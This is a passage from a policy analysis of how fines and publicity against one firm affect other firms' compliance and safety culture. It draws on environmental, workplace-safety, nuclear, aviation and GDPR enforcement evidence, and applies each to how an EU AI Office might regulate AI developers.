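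Later work supports the general result. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, studied 1,001 plants that made chemicals, metals, paper, food and other products. Plants that rarely had serious violations had even fewer when their state had recently been fining others. When the expected penalty rose by 10 percent, violations at these plants fell by about 1.5 to 2 percent. They didn't re-estimate the two-thirds figure or look at over-compliance. All three papers are by the same two economists and use the same kind of federal records, so a replication by someone else would add a lot.

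### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The mill studies can't separate the effect of a fine from the effect of its publicity, but a policy at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made it possible to do so. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't announce the cutoff publicly.

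An employer with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but the first was far more likely to appear in the local newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares other workplaces near employers just above this publicity cutoff with those near employers just below it. Because the employers' penalties were almost equal, any difference between the two groups of neighbours should come from the publicity. This design is stronger than that of the mill studies, which rely on the assumption that nothing else important changed in the state.

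In the working-paper version, Johnson (2017) estimated that an OSHA press release led to 73 percent fewer violations at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The improvement lasted at least three years. It also appeared when he counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which matters because a press release might change who complains to the agency.

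According to the published paper, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The working paper estimated 40 or more, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres, and Johnson (2022), a set of slides on the research, shows effects up to 50 kilometres away. OSHA would still need inspectors, because the press releases reported what inspectors had found.

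Only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff, so these cases involved some of the worst offenders. They clearly changed how other employers behaved, and the change seems to have gone beyond superficial compliance. Neighbouring workplaces improved at least as much on standards that the publicised employer hadn't broken as on those it had. They also had fewer serious accidents. In the three years after a penalty just above the cutoff, inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers were 47 percent less common among the neighbours. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is much less precise than the one for violations.

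The results are less informative about employers that were already careful. The press releases had their largest proportional effect on very high violation counts, which suggests that bad compliers responded most. Nearby workplaces in other sectors didn't respond. The managers of chemical and electroplating companies had likewise dismissed cases against firms unlike their own. If the AI Office's first penalty falls on a small company that makes companion chatbots, the laboratories building the most advanced models may think it concerns a different industry.

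Johnson thinks employers were mainly worried about their own workers, who might quit or demand safer conditions after reading about a dangerous workplace nearby. In the working paper, compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong. Press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline, according to an article by the American Economic Association. AI researchers may have similar bargaining power without a union, because rival companies are eager to hire them. But a press release about unanswered letters would give them little reason to ask how their own employer tests its models.

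Shimshack and Ward credit the regulator's reputation for the improvement at paper mills, while Johnson credits the employer's reputation with its workers. Neither had data on what managers believed, and a simple reminder could have produced some of the improvement. The records are good evidence that other firms changed their behaviour but much weaker evidence of why they did.

### Repeat offenders and firms with good records

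Regulators usually punish repeat offenders more harshly, and two studies of American pollution law seem to reach conflicting conclusions about this practice. The first, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), examines the EPA's list of "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines for air pollution.

Their 2018 working paper gives the example of an oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, during work to make the refinery more efficient, a valve that should have stayed open was closed, and a pipeline leaked benzene. The refinery went on the list. The next year it had another small release, of a kind it had had before, and the fine was twice as high. It came off the list in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

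Blundell and colleagues estimated that if the EPA stopped escalating but total fines stayed the same, the damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage at its current level, the EPA would have to increase fines by 519 percent. These numbers come from a simulation, because the EPA never abolished the list. The economists used seven years of records to estimate how much plant managers dislike fines, inspections and being on the list, and calculated how those managers would act under other rules. This assumes that managers weigh future penalties against the cost of new equipment, which the directors of Australian nursing homes apparently didn't do. The simulation also covers only how managers react to their own plant's record, not to a rival's fine.

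The second study is Shimshack and Ward's paper on the 1,001 plants. About a fifth of these plants were frequent violators, with at least four months of serious violations in roughly seven years. Regulators fined them about six times as much per violation as other plants. To see whether this was a good use of effort, Shimshack and Ward compared how much extra punishment it takes to prevent one more violation in each group. Their condition can be written as

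$$K=P\left(\frac{V}{g}-1\right).$$

Here *P* is the average penalty per violation, *V* is the share of plants in violation each month, and *g* measures how strongly *V* falls as penalties rise. *K* is the additional penalties the regulator has to impose per violation prevented. For frequent violators, *K* is 3,076 × (0.1307/0.0115 − 1), or about $31,900. For the other plants, it is 498 × (0.0041/0.00059 − 1), or about $3,000.

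The difference arises because a regulator rarely has to carry out its threats against plants that rarely break the rules, but must penalize frequent violators repeatedly. Each penalty takes staff time and provokes lawyers and politicians. Frequent violators respond more in absolute terms, but not by enough to make up for the extra staff time and opposition.

The two studies can both be right. Blundell and colleagues show that abolishing escalation would do considerable harm but making it steeper would achieve little. Shimshack and Ward show that regulators who already punish frequent violators much more harshly would prevent more violations by shifting a little effort to other firms, though they don't recommend equal penalties. This gives a new regulator a reason not to let generally compliant firms assume they are exempt while it pursues the worst ones.

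The tenfold difference depends on violations being cheap to find, as they are when plants report their own discharges. Finding a hidden failure at an AI developer could take months of expert work, which might cost the regulator more than it saves by rarely punishing.

Careful AI developers also promise to police themselves, and Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have studied when such promises lead to better behaviour. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports their early results on an EPA self-policing programme. Facilities that joined had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution, and regulators then scrutinised them less. But the improvement appeared only at facilities with clean records, not at those with poor records that had made the same commitment.

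Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines which facilities follow through on commitments to self-regulate, using a sample regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

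These results favour inspecting the whole industry frequently over making a few dramatic threats. They also give some support to trusting firms that have good records, although facilities chose whether to join the programme, and those that joined may have been improving anyway. The AI Office's records go back only a few months, so they offer little basis for such trust yet.

### What the records leave out

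All of these studies use outcomes that a plant measures, an inspector checks or a hospital records. As the multitask model predicts, a fine could improve the measured outcome while unmeasured work gets worse. A mill might reduce its discharges by moving two engineers from its chemical storage tanks to its treatment plant, and the discharge records would show only the improvement. The paper mills' discharges of solids also fell as a side effect, but this doesn't resolve the concern, because solids had their own legal limit and monthly report.

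Johnson's accident figures, the best evidence on this point, suggest that employers became safer and not just better at passing inspections. But the link between a missing guardrail and a fall is direct and well understood. Researchers know much less about which of an AI developer's written procedures prevent dangerous behaviour in its models, so better compliance with them might not reduce accidents in the same way.

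None of the studies of recorded behaviour measured safety culture. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* did link compliance to corporate culture, measured by how concerned a plant's managers and staff were about the environment. But it treated this concern as something a plant already had, and didn't test whether punishing another company would strengthen it.

Even the number of safety incidents that AI developers report, the obvious substitute for discharge meter readings, would be hard to interpret. Lower readings at a paper mill, if honest, mean that it is polluting less. If developers reported fewer incidents after a rival was fined, their models might have become safer, or their engineers might have stopped recording incidents.

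## Safety culture in nuclear power and aviation after a firm is punished

Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have tried for decades to observe what discharge and inspection records leave out, such as how staff react to a warning sign that no rule mentions. Both industries have also had punishments that almost everyone in the business knew about.

### How a conscientious organisation drifts

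On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule, but she concluded in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that they had largely followed the rules.

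After the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for. They accepted the risk because tests suggested that a ring with deeper damage would still seal, and there was a second ring behind it. Similar damage appeared on later flights and was sometimes worse. Each time, engineers put it through the formal review and accepted it, and each safe landing made the next acceptance easier. By 1985 they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them in 1981. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. A group takes small steps that each seem reasonable, and comes to treat a departure from its own standards as normal.

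Some people had drifted less than others. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Other accounts of the disaster put more weight than Vaughan's on the pressure to launch. But if Vaughan is right about the preceding years, fining another contractor for ignoring NASA's rules would have changed little, because these engineers were following the rules and had documented that they were. An AI developer could drift in the same way if it investigates a model's odd behaviour in a test, finds a reason to accept it, and then treats that decision as a precedent for the next model.

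### Measuring safety culture

Asking people is the easiest way to assess an organisation's safety culture, but the answer depends on who is asked. In Paylor (2007), the acting chief operating officer of the organisation that runs American air traffic control said it had "a very strong safety culture", while a safety official at the controllers' union said it practised "a blame and punishment culture". Surveys are also bad at detecting gradual departures from standards, because people who have come to see a deviation as normal will sincerely answer that they follow the standards.

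Another method is to count the errors and near misses that staff report, but the count is as hard to interpret in aviation as it would be at AI developers. GAIN Working Group E, made up of aviation safety specialists, argued in 2004 that an increase in reports is a healthy sign, although people also file more reports when they make more mistakes.

When inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) find a fault at a plant, they label it with the cultural weakness that contributed most, such as careless decision-making or a failure to fix a known problem. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) reports an internal NRC team's review of 15 years of these labels. Among plants in good standing, 42 percent of those with 14 or more labels for human performance in a year needed extra oversight the next year, compared with 18 percent of the others.

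So the labels have some predictive value, but more than half of the plants with the most labels had no serious trouble the following year. Inspectors also attached a label to about 80 percent of minor findings every year, so a plant's number of labels is close to its number of findings. The result may show only that plants with many small faults tend to have bigger ones later, which would be true even if the labels meant nothing.

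The count also depends on what inspectors decide to record. Minor findings fell by almost 75 percent between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC changed how inspectors made that decision. As a measure of safety culture, the count would have shown a large improvement at American nuclear plants even if their culture had not changed. Measures this crude could reveal the effect of one company's fine on another company's culture only if the effect were very large.

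### Nuclear operators inspect one another

Until 1979, American nuclear companies mostly kept to themselves. That year, part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the companies learned that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this idea. Within the year, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant in the country.

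The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. Every two years, INPO sent about 20 people, many on loan from other nuclear companies, to inspect each site. They spent two weeks there observing how people behaved, including how operators handled simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists so that plants wouldn't aim merely to satisfy the items on a list.

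INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down. One executive told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The industry's mutual insurer also charged well-graded plants less.

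INPO gained much of this authority through a case against a flagrant offender, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In the mid-1980s, inspectors reported that employees there were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly stern letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the National Commission, the rest of the industry concluded that INPO had "a great deal of clout".

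Peach Bottom is probably the best example of a punishment that helped spread care to other companies, but the penalty was only part of the reason. Other companies learned that they had to take INPO seriously, and INPO's inspectors were already due to visit them within two years to examine habits that a regulator can't see in documents. If INPO had only made an example of Peach Bottom and never visited anyone else, a company whose operators didn't sleep on duty would have had little to learn from it.

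Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following decades, and plants ran more efficiently. The National Commission gives INPO part of the credit. INPO's share is hard to determine because the NRC was also inspecting the plants and the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid another accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO inspected some plants too gently and has a conflict of interest because the industry funds it.

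AI developers could find this arrangement difficult to copy because an engineer on loan from a rival laboratory could learn many of their secrets. That risk is smaller at American nuclear plants, which use a small number of well-known designs. Oil regulators raised the same objection in 2010, and oil executives worried that cooperation on safety could expose them to antitrust claims.

### Davis-Besse and the plants that had done nothing wrong

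In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the water. Investigators blamed the plant's safety culture, including the lack of a questioning attitude.

The NRC also listed a failure to apply operating experience among the root causes. Operating experience is the industry's term for lessons from past events at a company's own plants and elsewhere. A company with this weakness is unlikely to learn much from a signal case, because the case only serves as a reminder to people who pay attention to what happens at other companies. Signal cases may therefore help such companies least, even though they most need the reminder.

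Davis-Besse's managers could have learned from a recent case at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) describes how many unresolved safety problems came to light there in the mid-1990s. The plant's licence required workers to let used fuel cool for 150 hours before moving it out of the reactor, but they often started earlier. The NRC fined Millstone's owner $2.1 million in 1997, a record at the time. The case may have improved other plants, but Davis-Besse's reactor lid still corroded over the next few years.

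In August 2004, the NRC's commissioners ordered changes to the oversight of every plant because the agency's own inspections had missed the problem at Davis-Besse. The NRC fined the plant's operator $5.45 million in 2005, so the fine can't have caused those changes. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, and others had called the NRC's neglect of safety culture a significant shortcoming. INPO also reviewed its own work after Davis-Besse.

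From 2006, NRC inspectors had to consider cultural causes whenever they found a significant enough fault, even at a plant with an excellent record. They also checked whether each plant fixed known problems, learned from events elsewhere and let staff raise concerns without fear. If four findings in a year were labelled with the same cultural cause, and officials doubted that the company could deal with the problem, the NRC formally raised it with the company. The commissioners rejected two stronger options, a regulation on safety culture and a routine inspection of it, and told their staff not to survey plant workers.

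The NRC sorts plants into columns by how serious their recent problems are, and examines safety culture more closely at plants in the worse columns. The table shows the main checks and how the 2023 review rated them.

| Column | Plant's recent record | Main check on safety culture | Rating by the NRC's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good standing | Labels on inspection findings | Partially effective |
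| 2 | Some safety-significant problems | Inspectors confirm that the company considered culture | Partially effective |
| 3 | Degraded | The NRC can evaluate culture itself | Mostly effective |
| 4 | Multiple or repeated problems | The NRC evaluates culture itself | Highly effective |

The highest rating is based on five plants, none of which fell back into the two worst columns after the NRC evaluated its safety culture. But two of the five, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, have since closed permanently, and plants at their worst tend to improve somewhat regardless of what the regulator does.

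At plants in good standing, the formal issues that the NRC opened helped inspectors see where problems might be developing but often didn't lead companies to act. A 2014 review found no link between these issues and a plant's performance. Some companies had several issues open for years without taking meaningful action. In 2015 the NRC raised the thresholds for opening an issue, and by the 2023 review no plant had met the new thresholds for human performance or for fixing known problems.

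The review also contains a warning about relying on a company's own analysis. Two companies with known cultural weaknesses entered Column 3 in 2008. Inspectors judged that each had correctly identified what was wrong with its safety culture, and decided not to evaluate the culture themselves. Both companies were back in Column 3 in 2010, and by 2011 one was in Column 4 and the other was under special oversight. A few years later, inspectors also relied on the analyses of two other companies, which then stayed out of serious trouble for a decade, but those companies had shown no earlier signs of a weak culture.

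The NRC asked one company to investigate whether people in its radiation protection department were afraid to raise concerns. The company found that they were and fixed the problem before the department's work got worse. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a regulator can improve the culture of a company in good standing without punishing anyone, if it knows which department to ask about. The AI Office's whistleblower tool could provide that kind of information.

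The NRC is now reducing much of this scrutiny. In January 2026 its commissioners approved broader, less specific labels for findings (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They also decided that several moderate problems together would no longer put a plant in Column 3, although the 2023 review had recommended looking more closely at such plants. In March they made the inspection of how plants fix problems smaller, narrower and less frequent (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). The total cut in routine inspection hours is 38 percent, which the NRC justifies by the industry's improved performance (*Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). Morgan Lewis expects inspectors to document fewer minor findings, which the labels depend on (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

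For about twenty years, Davis-Besse affected plants that had done nothing wrong, mostly because the regulator learned from it what to look for. This differs from the threat, reminder and reassurance that Thornton and colleagues describe. The AI Office would probably learn much less from a case over unanswered letters.

### What happened when pilots and controllers feared punishment

The people involved in an aviation near miss usually know the most about it. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was speeding down a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in poor visibility when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across in front of them and managed to stop. Dutch prosecutors took three air traffic controllers to court. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Afterwards, incident reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50 percent, Moxon wrote for the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

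This prosecution was close to a signal case aimed at careful people, and it seems to have done harm even without a sentence. Controllers who were not on trial stopped reporting, presumably because they concluded that an honest report could put them in court too.

Danish aviation had a similar drop in incident reports without any prosecution. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in the reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). Christensen, a director at the authority, wanted reports of even minor incidents because they can reveal when deviations are becoming normal, and he gave the Challenger disaster as an example.

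The Danish parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, controllers and mechanics must now report incidents or risk a fine. Someone who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined at work, unless there was an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or drug or alcohol abuse. Officials must keep the reports secret and can be punished for leaking them. Employers may still retrain controllers or take them off duty for safety reasons.

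Danish air traffic controllers went from filing about 15 reports a year to more than 900 in the first year of a new reporting system, set up by a law that gave immunity to people who filed reports. The increase for pilots was much smaller. Reports of problems in flight rose by just over 75 percent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark presented to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The same law also made reporting compulsory, promised secrecy and introduced a new category of reports for air traffic control, and any of these changes could have produced part of the increase.

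The reports seem to have been useful. They showed that planes and vehicles were often getting onto runways when they shouldn't, so the authority ran a safety campaign in late 2002. Among private pilots, it recorded 52 such incidents in 2003 and 9 in 2006. Pilots might have stopped reporting them, but this is less likely because total reports stayed at about 3,700 a year. Most of the problem involved leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout.

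However, aviation can become safer without more reports. In the years after two deadly collisions in 2001 and 2002, Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except reporting, according to FlightGlobal. Eurocontrol blamed most countries' lack of legal protection for people who report. But the assessment largely measured compliance with safety requirements, so it has the same limitation as the paper mills' records.

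### American aviation moves from penalties to correction

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told its inspectors that when a company or pilot was willing and able to comply, they should try to find the cause of a violation and fix it through counselling, training or better procedures instead of starting an enforcement case. The FAA still punishes intentional or reckless violations, and people who don't complete the agreed correction. The FAA's *Compliance Program* describes legal action as an option for those "who will not or cannot comply".

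GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that the office handling most of the FAA's oversight closed 4,998 enforcement actions in 2012 and 881 in 2019. But most of the drop across the agency was in milder measures such as warning letters, which fell from over 6,000 a year to under 2,000. Fines, suspensions and other legal actions fell only slightly. The median fine hardly changed, and the median suspension rose from 60 days to 90.

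So the FAA replaced many letters with conversations while continuing to punish the worst cases about as much as before. If warning letters do as little as Shimshack and Ward found at paper mills, the change reduced deterrence very little. Officials at six of the seven FAA field offices GAO interviewed said getting companies to cooperate had become easier. AIN's *GAO Seeks Better Oversight of FAA's Compliance Approach* (2020) adds that officials gave examples of companies that no longer felt they had to hide things.

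These are the opinions of people who run the programme or benefit from it. GAO found that five years after the change, the FAA had not properly evaluated whether it had made flying safer, and three of the eight offices involved had no plans to do so. GAO also noted that the FAA had let Southwest Airlines keep flying for nearly two years although many of its planes didn't comply with rules on weight and balance. An airline can cooperate in meetings but still be slow to fix its planes, and an inspector who values the relationship may tolerate the delay for too long.

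The policy is also easy to reverse, because it is only internal guidance. After a near-collision in Chicago in 2025, the US transport secretary said pilots who disobey air traffic controllers should lose their licences. In Aviation Week's *Will The FAA Reverse Its Compliance Philosophy?*, a lawyer who supports the current approach worried that the government might abandon it. People who have confided in a regulator for ten years may stop if they think its successor will use what they disclosed against them. The Danish promise is more secure because it is in an act of parliament.

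### Penalties that don't silence honest people

The evidence that fear suppresses reports is more direct than the evidence that punishing one company makes others more careful. Reports fell by half in both the Netherlands and Denmark, while the evidence that Peach Bottom changed other companies' habits comes mostly from the recollections of people in the industry. But the two drops are simple before-and-after comparisons in small countries, and a drop in reports is much easier to measure than an increase in care.

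Both claims could be true, because the penalties threatened different people. Peach Bottom's managers had ignored repeated warnings, so an honest operator elsewhere had no reason to see their dismissal as a threat. The Dutch controllers had been doing a difficult job in fog, and any of their colleagues could imagine being in their place. Denmark also kept penalties, but only for failing to report, leaking reports and gross negligence. This is close to the policy that follows from Livernois and McKenna's model.

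By the same reasoning, fining an AI company for refusing to answer the AI Office is unlikely to discourage careful developers from reporting incidents, but fining a developer based on its own incident report might well discourage them.

Johnson found that press releases about what inspectors had discovered at dangerous workplaces made nearby employers safer. In Denmark, reporting collapsed after the disclosure of incident reports that people had volunteered. A regulator can publicise its inspectors' findings and keep volunteered information confidential. As a compromise, INPO shared useful lessons with the whole industry after removing the name of the plant.

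Danish law, though, protects individual controllers who report a mistake in time from both prosecution and punishment by their employer, while the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on companies. If the AI Office promised not to fine developers for incidents they reported honestly, managers might be more willing to report them. But an engineer whose strange test result could delay a launch probably has more to fear from her own manager than from the AI Office.

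## The first fines under European data protection law and what other firms did

Eight years before the AI Office gained its powers, regulators in Europe had to decide whom to punish first under another new law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, including companies based elsewhere, and fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Every country has its own data protection authority, and in Germany every state has at least one.

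*Early GDPR Penalties* (Wolff and Atallah, 2021), a study of fines up to May 2020, points out that the law left these authorities considerable leeway. They used it in different ways. Slaughter and May's *Divergence, convergence and challenges* (2021) says the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked at the harm a breach had done and how far the organisation was to blame. In Germany, a court ruled in 2020 that a company's turnover should provide only a framework for the fine, not decide its size.

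### Who the regulators fined first

The earliest fines mostly went to companies that responded to regulators. The first German fine went to Knuddels, a chat app that had reported its own breach. Hackers had stolen and published the data of about 330,000 users, and the investigation showed that Knuddels had stored passwords in plain text, according to JD Supra. The regulator fined it only 20,000 euros, about 6 cents per user. GDPR.eu's *GDPR fines after one year* quotes the reason, the company's "exemplary cooperation", and the regulator also considered Knuddels's spending on better security. The regulator's head said he was not interested in competing for the highest fines (Cleary Cybersecurity and Privacy Watch, 2018).

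In January 2019 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google 50 million euros over how people set up a Google account on an Android phone. Users' consent to personalised advertising was invalid because it was neither specific nor unambiguous (Taylor Wessing, 2020). According to Andersen's *GDPR Implementation and Enforcement After One Year*, the CNIL also objected that Google's explanations were "diluted in several documents". The evidence was easy to get because anyone with a new Android phone could see the set-up screens, though Google could still dispute what the law required.

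In July 2019 the ICO announced fines for data breaches of £183.4 million for British Airways and £99.2 million for the hotel company Marriott (Hodge, *What we can learn from the biggest GDPR fines so far*). It cut them to £20 million and £18.4 million in October 2020. Both companies had been careless with customers' data, but neither had defied the regulator.

The early case most like a hidden failure at a careful developer involved the clothing chain H&M. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses and family problems. The notes came to light in 2019 only because a configuration error opened them to the whole company for a few hours. Hamburg's regulator, which might otherwise never have known to investigate, fined H&M 35.3 million euros the following year.

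Many cases were much smaller. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Analyzing Early GDPR Enforcement* mentions a 400,000-euro fine on a Portuguese hospital and Austrian cases about security cameras outside shops. By July 2020, regulators had issued 340 fines worth 158 million euros, almost a third of it from Google's fine, according to Help Net Security's *340 GDPR fines for a total of €158,135,806 issued since May 2018*. MediaPost reported that Spain had issued 99 of the fines and that the smallest fine overall was 90 euros, on a Hungarian hospital. USITC, a US government trade agency, put the total above $500 million by March 2020. Its figure is probably higher because it included the British Airways and Marriott fines at their announced size. USITC also noted that regulators issued few fines in the first year and then became much more aggressive.

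Carelessness seems to have been more common than defiance in later cases too. Saemann, Theis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating GDPR Fines in the Light of Data Flows*, analysed 856 fines and found that they resulted from a combination of technical and organisational problems. The early GDPR years are therefore a poor test of starting enforcement with firms that ignore the regulator, and a better test of whether fines on well-known or careless companies change how others behave.

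### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is much closer to being a non-responder. This American company collected billions of photographs of faces from websites without asking the people in them, and it sells police forces a tool for searching the photographs. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it between 20 million and 30.5 million euros. The French regulator, the CNIL, imposed its fine in 2022 after Clearview failed to answer a formal order to stop, and demanded another 5.2 million euros in 2023 because the company still had not complied. Clearview has no office in the EU and is not known to have paid any of these fines.

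Clearview did respond in Britain, by going to court. The ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, and Clearview won its appeal at a tribunal. DAC Beachcroft's *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf* reports that the ICO failed to get permission to appeal and applied again in October 2024. A year later a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply to Clearview and sent the case back to the first tribunal. It had taken more than three years from the fine just to settle whether the law covered the company.

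This is the problem in the ten-firm example, where a target that never gives way uses up the cases the regulator can bring. Europe could manage because it had dozens of authorities, and while several of them pursued Clearview the others could work on something else. The AI Office has no other authorities to take on the rest of its cases. But an AI developer that sells to European businesses has more to lose than Clearview did, since the Office can restrict its model or take it off the market.

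The Clearview cases may have had more effect on Clearview's customers than on Clearview itself. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police for using the tool, and a police force can't ignore a regulator in its own country. Nobody seems to have measured whether the fines on Clearview made other companies handle personal data more carefully.

### Hiring security staff

The best evidence that the threat of fines affected other firms comes from British job advertisements. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2023) studies two changes in the law. From 2015, the ICO no longer had to prove "substantial damage and distress" before it could fine a company under the rules on marketing calls, emails and cookies. In 2018, the Data Protection Act, which brought the GDPR into British law, raised the maximum fine from £500,000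 to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

The researchers used 5,783 ICO cases against 1,819 firms to identify the industries the regulator dealt with most. They then compared the share of job advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills in the most exposed quarter of industries with the share in the rest, before and after each change. They compared advertisements within the same local area so that a regional boom would not distort the results.

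After the first change, the share in exposed industries rose by an extra 0.26 percentage points, or 26 percent of its 2015 level. After the second, the increase was 52 percent. When Koutroumpis and colleagues looked only at service industries, the first result became less reliable and the second fell to 42 percent.

Most of the firms behind these numbers had never paid a fine. The ICO issued about five penalties a year to businesses in these data, compared with 329 cases of advice and 478 requests for a single corrective step. Penalties became less frequent after the maximum fine rose, yet demand for security staff grew fastest in that period. This suggests that firms responded more to the possible size of a fine than to how often the ICO issued one. The fines announced against British Airways and Marriott in mid-2019 may have contributed to the growth in demand, but the study can't separate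 their effect from that of the new law. The Act also required companies to report serious breaches within 72 hours, which would give them a reason to hire security staff even without the fear of a fine.

Firms that worked with a lot of data responded, and those with plenty of cash increased their demand more than others. Less data-intensive firms showed no significant change. Leading AI developers have both the data and, usually, the money. However, a job advertisement shows only that a company wants to hire someone, not that its managers will listen to that person before a launch. The stronger rules also hurt exposed industries, where about 12 percent fewer new firms entered and 13 percent more closed.

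The UK government's *Impact of GDPR on cyber security outcomes* comes a little closer to measuring culture. Most organisations it studied said they gave cybersecurity a higher priority than three years earlier, including at board level, and most said they were spending more on it. These findings are self-reported, so they have the same weakness as the environmental managers' accounts of their reviews.

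### Longer privacy policies that were no easier to read

Researchers can also use the GDPR to compare a rule that is easy to check with one that is hard to check. A privacy policy has to list certain facts, such as what data a firm collects and how long it keeps them. It also has to be "concise, transparent, intelligible" and written in plain language. An official can check the facts against a list but has no agreed way to decide whether the language is plain enough.

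*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) models the choice as a game between a firm and a regulator. In an example with invented numbers, a policy is worth 10 to the firm, and meeting each requirement costs 3. If the regulator finds a breach, the firm ends up with nothing. An inspection finds missing facts 90 percent of the time but poor readability only 60 percent.

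A regulator with enough staff checks both. A firm that neglects readability saves 3 and would have 7 left, but it has only a 40 percent chance of keeping that 7, so its expected return is 2.8. Full compliance leaves it with 4, so it complies.

A regulator that can check only one requirement per policy has to vary its choice, or firms would always neglect the other requirement. Say it checks readability 60 percent of the time and the list of facts 40 percent. It then catches either shortcut 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 or 0.4 × 0.9). Each shortcut is worth 7 × 0.64 = 4.48 to the firm, more than the 4 from full compliance, so every firm neglects something. In equilibrium, 60 percent neglect readability and 40 percent neglect the facts, since with any other split the regulator would find more breaches by changing what it checks. The regulator's small budget leads to poor compliance with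 both rules, but compliance is worse with the vague rule on readability.

To test this, Ganglmair and colleagues collected more than 585,000 privacy policies that over 75,000 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021. After the GDPR, the amount of required information rose by 50 to 80 percent, depending on the measure. Their main measure of readability is a score for German texts,

$$F=180-L-58.5\,W,$$

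where *L* is the average number of words in a sentence and *W* is the average number of syllables in a word. A text with 20 words per sentence and 2.1 syllables per word scores about 37, close to the average policy before the GDPR. Anything below 50 counts as difficult. The German text of the GDPR itself scores 8.83.

The average readability score fell by 3 to 4 percent. Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, tried 33 readability measures, and 22 showed a decline. But a measure the researchers had chosen because it best matched human judgments showed a small improvement. It is safer to conclude that readability didn't clearly improve than that it got worse.

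As the model predicts, readability declined less in German states whose regulators had larger budgets. It also declined less in industries that the ICO had investigated more often in Britain, which the researchers treat as a sign of where German firms expected scrutiny. Larger budgets had no comparable effect on the easily checked facts, which firms were already disclosing.

Firms whose policies had been hard to read improved them, while firms whose policies had been easy to read made them harder to read. Gambato and colleagues found no evidence that this was simply a general drift towards the average. Policies became two to three times as long on average, so firms may have added facts at the expense of clear writing, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would suggest. The firms with readable policies got worse at something regulators found hard to check. This is the nearest thing in the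 GDPR research to evidence about careful firms, although they were not reacting to a particular fine.

### Reject buttons

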